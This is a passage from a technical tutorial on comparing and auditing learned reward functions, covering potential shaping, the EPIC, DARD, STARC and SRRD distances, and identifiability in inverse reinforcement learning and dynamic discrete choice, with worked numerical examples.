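| Reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy | 0 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copy is the reference reward doubled and then shaped with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. For example, the move from A to B gets 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 4. The wrong reward leaves out the 2 points for staying in B.

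The raw L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) from the reference is 5 for the harmless copy but only 2 for the wrong reward, so the copy looks worse.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a simple canonicalisation called Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. It requires a fixed policy π, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for both rewards. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π, computed with the reward that is being canonicalised. VAL uses this value as a potential:

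c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

Averaging over the successor S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping a reward with any potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the value terms cancel the shaping.

Let π be the policy that always stays. Under the reference, its value is 0 in A and 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 in B. The reward for going from A to B becomes 1 − 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the reward for going from B to A becomes 0 − 4 + 0 = −4. Both "stay" rewards become 0, as they always do with this policy.

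| Reward | Canonicalised | Normalised | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0, 3, 0, −4) | (0, 0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0 |
| Copy | (0, 6, 0, −8) | (0, 0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0 |
| Wrong | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.89 |

On this scale, exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart and uncorrelated ones about 1.41 apart.

The new distances match the behaviour that each reward produces. Starting in A, the best policy under the reference goes to B and stays there, for a return of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The same policy is optimal under the copy. Under the wrong reward, only leaving A earns anything, so the optimal policy goes back and forth forever. Its return under the reference is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … ≈ 1.33.

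### Potential shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes geometrically what canonicalisation removes. It treats the environment as a graph, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows. On an ordinary graph, the gradient of a function Φ assigns each arrow the change Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Adding a discount factor γ gives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The return of a trajectory is then the analogue of a line integral, which adds up a quantity along a path.

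In physics, a force is conservative if the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. The analogous property for a reward is that all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return. Shaping terms with a bounded potential have this property, and Jenner and colleagues prove the converse, that any bounded reward with this property is a shaping term.

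This leads to a local check, the counterpart of the curl in vector calculus, which compares the returns of two routes of two steps each with the same start and end. If the reward is a shaping term, the returns are equal for every such pair of routes. The converse also holds, provided that any two transitions out of a state can lead to a common state one step later.

The two-state environment meets that condition. Subtracting twice the reference from the copy leaves (0, 2, −2, −4). From A to B in two steps, staying and then going gives a discounted total of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, while going and then staying gives 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. The other three pairs of routes also have equal totals, so the remainder is pure shaping. For the wrong reward, no multiple of the reference makes the totals equal in every pair. The two routes from A back to A have equal totals only if the multiple is 1, and then the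 routes from A to B give 0 and −1.

The 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell assumes that nothing is known about the environment, but an auditor usually knows something, such as that a robot cannot jump across a room. Jenner and colleagues use the same framework to extend the theorem to this case. They show that ruling out such transitions does not make any additive change other than potential shaping harmless, as long as different actions could lead to any two possible successors of a state.

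They also prove that every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a remainder orthogonal to all shaping terms. The remainder has the smallest L2 norm of any reward in its shaping class, which makes it a natural representative of that class. When all transitions have equal weight, the remainder's rewards on transitions out of each state add up to γ times its rewards on transitions into that state.

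In the example, the reference's remainder is (−0.8, 0.1, 1.3, −0.6), the copy's is exactly twice that, and the wrong reward's is (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). After normalisation, the copy is again at distance 0, but the wrong reward is now at 1.33 instead of 0.89. The copy is equivalent to the reference under both canonicalisations, but the wrong reward's distance depends on which one is used, so a threshold chosen for one does not apply to the other.

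### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. The auditor chooses a distribution over states and another over actions. Drawing a successor S′ and an action A independently from them and averaging R(s, A, S′) gives m(s), the average reward for leaving s. With S as another independent draw from the state distribution, the canonicalised reward is

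C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) − γE[m(S)]

Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it lowers their average, m(s), by the same amount. Subtracting m(s) therefore cancels the Φ(s) term. Adding γm(s′) likewise cancels the γΦ(s′) term. The remaining potential terms are γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which sum to zero because S and S′ have the same distribution.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to the Pearson distance:

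D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation does not depend on scale, so computing D normalises the rewards and compares them in one step. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that D is half the L2 distance between the normalised rewards if the coverage distribution is the same one used to canonicalise them.

On the three-by-three grid, the EPIC distance is 0 between Sparse and Dense and 0.27 between Path and Cliff. EPIC therefore detects a difference between Path and Cliff that someone watching an optimal agent could miss.

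Gleave and colleagues also tried two methods that are more obvious than EPIC. One correlates the total returns of whole episodes. This fails when episodes start in different states, because shaping changes each return by −Φ(s₀). If both rewards contain the same very large potential, it outweighs everything else in the returns and the distance approaches 0. If the potentials are opposite, the distance approaches 1. The other method uses gradient descent to search for the closest member of the equivalence class. In a task where an agent pushes a mass along a line, these methods gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The search took 31 hours, while EPIC took less than two.

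EPIC comes with a bound on regret. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B, and let G_A be the expected return under R_A. Then

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. At every time step, each transition is at most K times as likely under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution. The regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in environments the auditor has not seen. But the bound is very loose. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, this largest K makes the factor multiplying ‖R_A‖₂ and the distance 64 million.

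The condition on coverage is easy to violate in practice. In a maze where the agent must get around a wall, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to make their own method, EPIC, fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random actions and 0.00005 on data from an expert, both lower than for any of their learned rewards. Yet a policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. Random exploration rarely reached the spot and the expert almost never did, but a policy optimised for Mirage goes straight there. Using data from a mixture of random and expert actions raised the distance to 0.397.

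Distances were more informative for the rewards learned in the same maze. The reward learned by regression and the one learned from preferences were both within 0.10 of the true reward, and policies trained on them performed nearly as well as an expert. The two rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were between 0.40 and 0.93 away, and policies trained on them performed poorly. The pattern held when the researchers moved the wall.

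### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC draws the successor state independently of the current state, so it uses rewards for transitions that cannot happen. Suppose the reference reward in the two-state example does not depend on the successor, and a learned reward matches it except that it gives 10 points for choosing to stay in A but arriving in B. No agent in this environment can collect those points. Yet with uniform distributions the EPIC distance is 0.62, even if the correlation is computed over only the four possible transitions.

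Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If the environment might change, a difference on a currently impossible transition could matter later. But such a transition lies outside a neural network's training data, so the network's output there may be arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It computes each average m only over successors that a model of the environment predicts, and it replaces EPIC's last term with a more local one:

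C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a successor of s, and S″ is a successor of s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can pair an S′ with an S″ that is not its successor, but the jump between them is short. DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

In a simulation where an agent steers between bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues fitted a network to a shaped version of the true reward. Policies trained on this network did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. On data from random actions, the network's DARD distance from the true reward was 0.028, while its EPIC distance was 0.690. The researchers then trained another network on randomly recombined transitions like those in EPIC's formula, which can be impossible, and its EPIC distance was only 0.014. This is good evidence that the impossible transitions caused the first network's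 large EPIC distance.

In a second simulation, Reacher, a robot arm must touch a target. EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although their policies had returns of 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, but that gap is small for such a large difference in performance. DARD's ranking was therefore useful here, but the size of its distances was not very informative.

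DARD also assumes that the transition model is accurate and that the dynamics will change little in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robotics tasks with very short time steps. Subtracting local averages then leaves mostly noise.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues raise the more basic objection that DARD may move a reward out of its original equivalence class. The last term in DARD's formula cannot be split into a function of s plus a function of s′, as a shaping term can. Transforming the reward a second time may therefore change it further. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD, and impossible transitions can still affect it. In their counterexample, three states follow a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions are zero on every possible transition but reward different actions on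 impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both reward functions, yet the DARD distance between the two is above zero.

### STARC and normalised regret

The VAL distance in the two-state example is a Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metric. To compute a STARC metric, the auditor first canonicalises both rewards. The canonicalisation must be linear, may change a reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and must give two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways. The auditor then divides each canonicalised reward by its norm, using any norm, and measures the distance between the results with any norm or with a measure that stays within constant factors of one. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

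Skalse, Motwani and colleagues argue that EPIC's regret bound limits the wrong quantity. The bound is proportional to ‖R_A‖₂, the size of the reward over all transitions, including those that cannot affect any policy. They argue that the return an agent loses should instead be measured relative to the range between the best and worst policies' returns. A loss of 1 is small if that range is 1,000 but close to the worst possible if it is 1.1. They prove that EPIC does not bound regret as a share of this range in any environment.

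The two-state example shows how this can happen. The reference and its negative order all policies in opposite ways. If both assign a reward of 1,000 to choosing to stay in A and arriving in B, the orderings remain opposite because this transition is impossible, but the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation. With uniform coverage of all eight combinations of state, action and successor, the EPIC distance is about 0.003. EPIC's bound still holds because ‖R_A‖₂ is now very large.

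A STARC distance d does bound this share. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy under R₁ and R₂. Then there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues call this property soundness. In their proof, a small distance means that the two standardised rewards are close on every transition. Any policy's expected return is then nearly the same under both, because discounting limits how far small differences can add up. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then π₁'s return under the standardised R₁ can exceed π₂'s by at most twice the largest difference in any policy's return between the two standardised rewards. Undoing the normalisation multiplies this bound by the size of the canonicalised R₁, which is at most a constant times the range of J₁.

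The bound applies to any two policies, not only to optimal ones. In the example, the wrong reward's optimal policy loses 1.67 of a possible 3 points, but another policy does worse. It leaves A with probability 2/3 at each step and always leaves B at once, and its return is 1 under both rewards. The policy that is best under the reference also has a return of 1 under the wrong reward, so the two policies are equally good by that measure. Replacing the best policy with the other one loses 2 of the 3 points under the reference.

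STARC metrics are also complete, meaning they give a matching lower bound on regret. If the distance is large, some pair of policies has a large regret. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can guarantee this for every environment. For instance, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem because it measures distance relative to one environment. An auditor who expects different dynamics in deployment has to calculate the distance using those dynamics.

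Any two distances that are sound and complete stay within constant factors of each other. In a later summary with the same title, Skalse (2025) concludes that nobody can improve on STARC metrics without giving up some of their properties. That is true of the guarantees, but the constants can be large and depend on the environment. In the two-state example, 0.89 and 1.33 are both valid STARC distances for the same pair of rewards. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

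Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters by comparing 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies. It was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL with L2 norms. Using L1 norms raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered even more for EPIC's canonicalisation, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with norms based on the largest single entry. Random rewards in random environments may not resemble the errors of a trained reward model, so these figures are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how accurate they would be in an audit.

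For a language model whose whole response is one action, VAL is easy to compute. The value of a prompt under π is the average score of π's responses to it, so the auditor canonicalises by subtracting that average from each score. If the auditor scores the same sampled responses with both models, a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels exactly, even with few samples. The auditor then divides each model's scores by a single number for that model, because dividing separately for each prompt would hide margins that are too large only on medical questions. If the developer will keep β fixed, a change of scale is not harmless and the auditor should skip the division.

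### Other kinds of reference

STARC compares the ordering of all policies, which is stricter than some uses require. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines distance according to the application. One of its measures is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment.

Sometimes the reference is a person's ranking of behaviours rather than a numerical reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ordering of trajectory distributions agrees with such a ranking. The paper proves that shaping does not affect this ordering over an infinite horizon if the distributions have the same starting states. If the starting states differ, the −Φ(s₀) term that distorts comparisons of episode returns could also change this ordering.

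Two rewards can also have a distance of zero without being equally easy to learn from. In Wiewiora's classic analysis, shaping affects learning in the same way as starting with different value estimates. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of agents navigating with a limited view, notes that this equivalence is exact only if the potential is zero in terminal states, the algorithm treats time limits correctly, and the training code does not normalise the reward. If the distance is zero but a policy trained on the learned reward does worse than one trained on the reference, one of these details may be the cause.

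### Sparsely sampled transitions

All these formulas average over transitions, but an auditor often has only a small sample of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a ten-by-ten grid. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If rewards for the other transitions are missing, EPIC's averages are inaccurate because the usual estimate still divides by the number of transitions under full coverage.

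The effect was measured in an environment with eight states, where the unshaped reward was always 1 and the potentials were random values between -20 and 20. With every transition sampled, EPIC gave the same canonical reward for a chosen transition in all 1,000 simulations. The standard deviation of that reward rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and to 7.36 with 77% missing. At 77%, most of the shaping that EPIC should have removed remained.

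Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes its averages over transitions that are likely to be in the sample:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are the successors of s′ and s, respectively. S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled transitions, and S₄ contains their successors. Because these four sets have different distributions, the first three averages alone would not fully cancel the potential. The other four averages cancel the rest, using S₅ and S₆, the successors of S₁ and S₂, respectively. Only the last two averages involve pairs of states that may not follow one another, and some of those pairs will still be in the sample.

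If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the ratio of remaining shaping to reward is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove these limits assuming that the sample includes nearly all the transitions that follow the dynamics. The limits describe the worst case, so a method with a lower limit can still have a larger error in a particular case. With the potentials from the eight-state example, even SRRD's limit is 6.7 times the largest possible canonical reward.

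In two environments built on 20-by-20 grids, the researchers compared samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always zero. SRRD's estimates approached zero with less data than EPIC's or DARD's. When agents could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% however many trajectories the researchers collected, and EPIC did little better than a comparison without canonicalisation.

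Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, comparing rewards that were either written by hand or inferred from the behaviour. Over 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The advantage was clearest for the hand-written rewards, and the researchers had added random shaping to many of these. On the grid, for example, SRRD was 75.8% accurate with hand-written rewards and EPIC was 69.3% accurate. Inferred rewards may differ in ways other than shaping, and SRRD does not remove those differences.

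The comparison did not include STARC. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that VAL requires a value function, and that estimating one can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. This objection is fair for large environments with many steps, but not for one-step language-model rewards, where the value is just an average score.

### Judging an estimated distance

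In large environments an auditor can only estimate the distance between two rewards, and the estimate may be far from zero even when the rewards are equivalent. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested VAL with L2 norms in Reacher, where a neural network has to approximate the value function. They compared the true reward with four others whose approximate distances from it they knew in advance.

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate |
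|---|---|---|
| Randomly shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less valuable target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, and the researchers note that this is enough for ranking candidates. But an auditor with a single learned reward and an estimate of 0.90 could easily conclude that something was badly wrong.

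Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. This doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Independent noise in the two canonicalised rewards would explain both, because it weakens any correlation and moves every distance towards 1.41. If noise made up 40% of the variance in each, two equivalent rewards would have a correlation of 0.6 and a distance of 0.89, while exact opposites would be 1.79 apart.

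The estimation method greatly affects the measured distance. Wulfe and colleagues obtained a distance of 0.00 for a shaped copy in their version of Reacher, with both EPIC and DARD. Their estimates average both rewards over the same sampled transitions, so the shaping cancels almost exactly. Separately trained value networks make different errors, which do not cancel.

Gleave and colleagues compute a confidence interval for the EPIC distance by repeating the calculation with 30 random seeds and resampling the results. The interval shows how much the estimate varies from run to run, but not whether all the estimates are too high. If they are, the interval could exclude zero (for example, 0.88 to 0.92) even if the true distance were zero.

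To learn what estimates to expect when the difference is harmless, an auditor can make many copies of the reference, shape each with a different random potential, and estimate each copy's distance from the reference in the same way as for the learned reward, with the same sample size and the same training of value networks. These estimates form a reference distribution. With 99 copies, a learned reward that was just another shaped copy would have a 1% chance of having a larger estimated distance than all of them. If the copies ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, an estimate of 0.90 would be no evidence of misspecification, but 1.26 would be strong evidence.

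This reasoning holds only if the random potentials resemble the shaping potential Φ in the learned reward, since a larger potential is harder to estimate and leaves more noise. The auditor can roughly estimate the size of Φ from the value functions. If the learned reward is c times the reference plus shaping, its value function is c times the reference's value function minus Φ. The auditor can estimate c by dividing the norm of the canonicalised learned reward by that of the canonicalised reference, then estimate Φ by subtracting the learned reward's value function from c times the reference's.

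The auditor should also run the calculation on a few rewards with known errors, such as one with a second target. If their distances fall within the range of the harmless copies, the test cannot reliably detect errors of that kind, and a learned reward in the same range may have them too. If the learned reward's distance falls outside the range, it differs from the reference by more than shaping and noise, but the distance does not show whether the resulting regret is acceptable.

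## Finding assumptions that data can refute when there is no reference

Without a reference reward, an auditor can still check whether a learned reward fits the data, given the assumptions behind it. A good fit is evidence for the model only if a false model would probably have fitted worse. Some models can fit any behaviour, so even a perfect fit is not evidence that they are correct.

### Models that can fit any behaviour

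Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is a weight λ times the entropy of the expert's action probabilities, so the expert sometimes takes every action but takes better ones more often. Pick any policy π of this kind, any discount rate γ below 1 and any function v of the state. The reward

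R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

then makes π the expert's best policy and v its value function.

With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknowns, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, an algorithm fits 40 unknowns to 30 observations. The ten left over are the values of v. They enter the reward as potential shaping, so they are harmless as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. A wrong γ is not harmless, but the formula works for every γ, so no policy can show that the analyst assumed the wrong one.

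Economists met this problem in dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning. A person repeatedly chooses among a few options, and the economist infers each option's utility, which plays the role of the reward. In every period, a random shock that only the person sees raises or lowers each option's utility. Under the usual assumption about these shocks, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values. An option's value is its current utility plus the discounted value of what follows. Cao and colleagues' expert follows the same rule when λ = 1.

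Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that such choices alone cannot determine the discount factor γ. Abbring and Daljord (2019) explain the construction behind the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For any γ, if the utility of one reference option is set to zero, the choice probabilities determine that option's value in each state. Adding the log odds of choosing another option over the reference gives the other option's value. Subtracting the discounted future value then leaves its current utility, and all of these steps work whatever the data.

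Suppose a machine is either good or worn. Repairing it makes it good next period, and running it makes it worn. The owner repairs a good machine 10% of the time and a worn one 50% of the time. With the utility of repairing set to zero, these probabilities imply that starting the next period with a good machine is worth log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 more than starting it with a worn one. Running the machine therefore sacrifices 1.61γ in future value. The log odds of running it are 2.20 when it is good and 0 when it is worn, so the current utility of running it must be

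2.20 + 1.61γ for a good machine, and 1.61γ for a worn one

If γ = 0, the utilities are 2.20 and 0, and the owner repairs worn machines half the time without considering the future. If γ = 0.9, they are 3.65 and 1.45, so running a worn machine is profitable today, and the owner repairs it half the time only to protect later income. Both explanations reproduce the 10% and the 50% exactly, but they predict different behavior if the owner learned that the machine would be scrapped after this period. The owner would still repair a worn machine 50% of the time under the first explanation, but only 19% of the time under the second.

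### Restrictions that make an assumption testable

Outside knowledge of the rewards can determine γ. If the auditor knew that running a worn machine is worth 1 more today than repairing it, 1.61γ would have to equal 1, so γ would be 0.62. If the known difference were 2, γ would have to be 1.24, and the data would refute the model, which requires γ to be below 1.

Auditors rarely know a utility exactly, but they may know that two situations offer the same current utility and different futures. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord give an example from drug insurance under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Patients paid 25% of drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. Filling a prescription costs the patient the same today at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, and presumably does as much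 good. A patient who ignores the future behaves the same way at both levels, while one who looks ahead cuts back as the higher price approaches.

The restriction becomes an equation with γ as its only unknown. The observed difference in log odds between the two situations must equal γ times the difference in future stakes. Those stakes also depend on γ, so the equation may have several solutions. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, the same choices fit both γ = 0.34, with large future stakes, and γ = 0.95, with small ones. In another, no γ between 0 and 1 solves the equation, so the data refute the model.

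But a false exclusion restriction may also have a solution, and then the analyst gets a wrong γ and wrong utilities that fit the data perfectly. The analyst cannot detect this error from the data, so they have to justify the restriction on other grounds.

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use weaker knowledge about the shape of the utilities, for example that a payoff rises with the market price. In a model with J states, J restrictions determine the utilities once the discount factor γ is known. Setting one option's utility to zero in every state supplies exactly J. One more restriction usually narrows γ to a few values, and any beyond that are overidentifying, which makes the assumptions testable. Inequality restrictions give a range for γ instead.

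Hao and colleagues applied this to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa. The assumption that payoffs rise with market profitability was enough to put γ between 0.681 and 0.848 for a group who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Most studies of this kind fix γ between 0.9 and 0.99, which conflicts with this very mild assumption for these farmers.

Time can supply a restriction too. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, assume that utilities and transition probabilities stay constant while the horizon gets closer. Their example is another repair problem:

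| Date | Repairs, good condition | Repairs, worn condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

Subtracting the log odds at one date from those at the next cancels the constant utilities and leaves the product of γ, the effect of repair on the next state, and the change in what a good machine is worth. With two dates, any γ fits, because the analyst can adjust the unknown change in worth to match. A third date gives a second equation, so the analyst can eliminate that unknown and find γ = 0.80.

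Two dates are enough for a test, however. Repair lowers the chance of wear by 20 percentage points whether a machine is good or worn, so the log odds must change by the same amount in both cases. Here both rise by 0.106 between the first two dates. If the changes had differed, the auditor could have rejected the model without knowing anything about γ.

### False assumptions about the person

Some false assumptions will pass every available test, so an auditor needs to know which ones do harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider an algorithm that fits a model of one kind of expert to unlimited data from another kind. They ask when every reward that fits the data is still equivalent to the true one. The table summarises their results for an unchanged environment.

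| False assumption | What the learned reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| Wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational expert | The ordering of all policies |
| Wrong entropy weight λ for an entropy-maximising expert | The ordering of all policies |
| Boltzmann form is wrong, but the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The optimal policies |
| Expert is not perfectly optimal, as assumed | Nothing guaranteed |
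| Wrong discount rate | Nothing guaranteed |
| Wrong transition probabilities | Nothing guaranteed |

A wrong noise level only rescales the reward, provided the person is equally reliable in every state. If they are careful in some states and careless in others, the case belongs in the third row, where the algorithm still finds the best actions but may misjudge how much worse the others are.

Assuming the wrong discount rate changes the inferred reward. Suppose a person with γ = 0.7 can have a reward of 1 now or 2 in three steps. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.7³ = 0.69 now, so the person takes the 1. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes from this choice that the later reward is at most 1/0.9³ = 1.37, which rules out the true value of 2.

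If the choices are noisy, the analyst can compute an exact value for the later reward, but it is even further off. With β = 1, the person waits for the later reward 42% of the time. An analyst who knows that the immediate reward is 1 would infer that the later one is 2 × (0.7/0.9)³ = 0.94. This learned reward predicts the 42% perfectly, yet an agent using it to choose between the two rewards with no delay would take the one that is actually smaller.

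In this example a smaller mistake does less damage. An analyst who assumed 0.71 would arrive at 1.92. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that slightly wrong discount rates or dynamics are not guaranteed to give roughly the right policies, although their 2023 paper had presumed they would. If actions affect what happens next, then no matter how small the error in the discount rate, some rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly are at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true reward, on a scale where exactly opposite rewards are 1 apart. The same holds for wrong transition probabilities.

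The extreme cases for the discount rate need an enormous shaping potential, which the analyst in the example ruled out by allowing only two nonzero rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid the worst cases, but the true reward must be among those that remain. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of the person could cause large errors in the learned reward and that better models reduced them. This suggests that accuracy is worth pursuing even though the theorems give no guarantee for an almost correct model.

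Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. If a reward is tiny, the expert's choices are close to random, and so are the choices of an expert with the opposite reward. Sampling error can then make one expert look like the other. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't prevent this, because harmless potential shaping can account for nearly all of that size.

Learning the reward and the model of the person together does not remove the need for these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a single dataset always allows degenerate solutions, and that preferring simple explanations does not rule them out. For instance, a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative.

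### Adding environments and other sources of data

Observing choices at a second delay would expose the analyst's mistake about the discount rate. If the reward of 2 arrives after one step instead of three, it is worth 1.4 today, and the person waits 60% of the time. The analyst, who puts the reward at 0.94 and γ at 0.9, predicts 46%. The prediction can fail because the analyst assumes an exclusion restriction, namely that the later reward's value on arrival does not depend on the delay.

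Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two experts who are assumed to share a reward but who face different transition probabilities or have different discount rates. If the two settings differ enough, at most one reward, up to an added constant, explains both policies. If no reward does, the data refute the assumptions.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for when two experts "differ enough" that an analyst can check before collecting any choices. Each state and action gives one equation linking the two experts' unknown value functions. With n states there are 2n unknowns, and the coefficient matrix must have rank 2n − 1, which is one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour can reveal the remaining constant.

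With 10 states and 4 actions, two policies provide 60 numbers. If the condition holds, they determine 39 of the reward's 40 numbers, which leaves 21 overidentifying restrictions. Two identical settings would leave 30, because the experts' policies would have to match exactly, but the second setting would add no information about the reward. An auditor may want data from both different and repeated settings, since repeating a setting is a good test of whether people behave consistently.

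Some ambiguity remains however many environments the expert is observed in. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. If nobody can influence the weather, a bonus for sunny days doesn't change any decision, so it can't be detected from the expert's choices. The bonus is harmless for the same reason, unless the reward is later given to a system that can influence that part of the state.

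Meeting the rank condition also does not guarantee a usable estimate. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study firms whose payoffs depend on what their rivals do, using changes in rivals' behaviour as the source of variation. If a rival enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three situations, the condition may be satisfied, but the situations are nearly the same. In the simplest case, a tenfold reduction in variation requires about a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

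This problem was serious in the US airline routes that Liu and Lin examined. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 observations, so its behaviour gave American little variation to respond to. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that span would take about 35 times as much information. Cao and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the coefficient matrix. A very large ratio means that small errors in the estimated policies will cause large errors in the reward.

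Other kinds of data add restrictions in the same way. If the same people also compare pairs of outcomes, the reward that explains their comparisons should agree with the one that explains their actions, and the comparisons must be consistent with a single score for each outcome. Limiting the reward to a few features, such as speed and comfort, also adds restrictions because it leaves fewer unknowns. If the data then contradict the model, the cause may be an omitted feature.

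### Hansen's J test

In a finite sample, overidentifying restrictions never hold exactly, even if the model is true. Abbring and Daljord give an example with two restrictions. With exact choice probabilities, one holds at γ = 0.17 and 0.90 and the other at 0.07 and 0.90, so γ must be 0.90. They then add noise too small to change any probability at two decimal places. Now one restriction holds at 0.16 and 0.91 and the other at 0.25 and 0.68, so no value of γ satisfies both.

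The J test, which the economist Lars Peter Hansen published in 1982, checks whether such mismatches are larger than chance would produce. It has five steps.

1. Write each restriction as a quantity that should be zero on average if the model is true, such as an observed log odds minus the predicted one.
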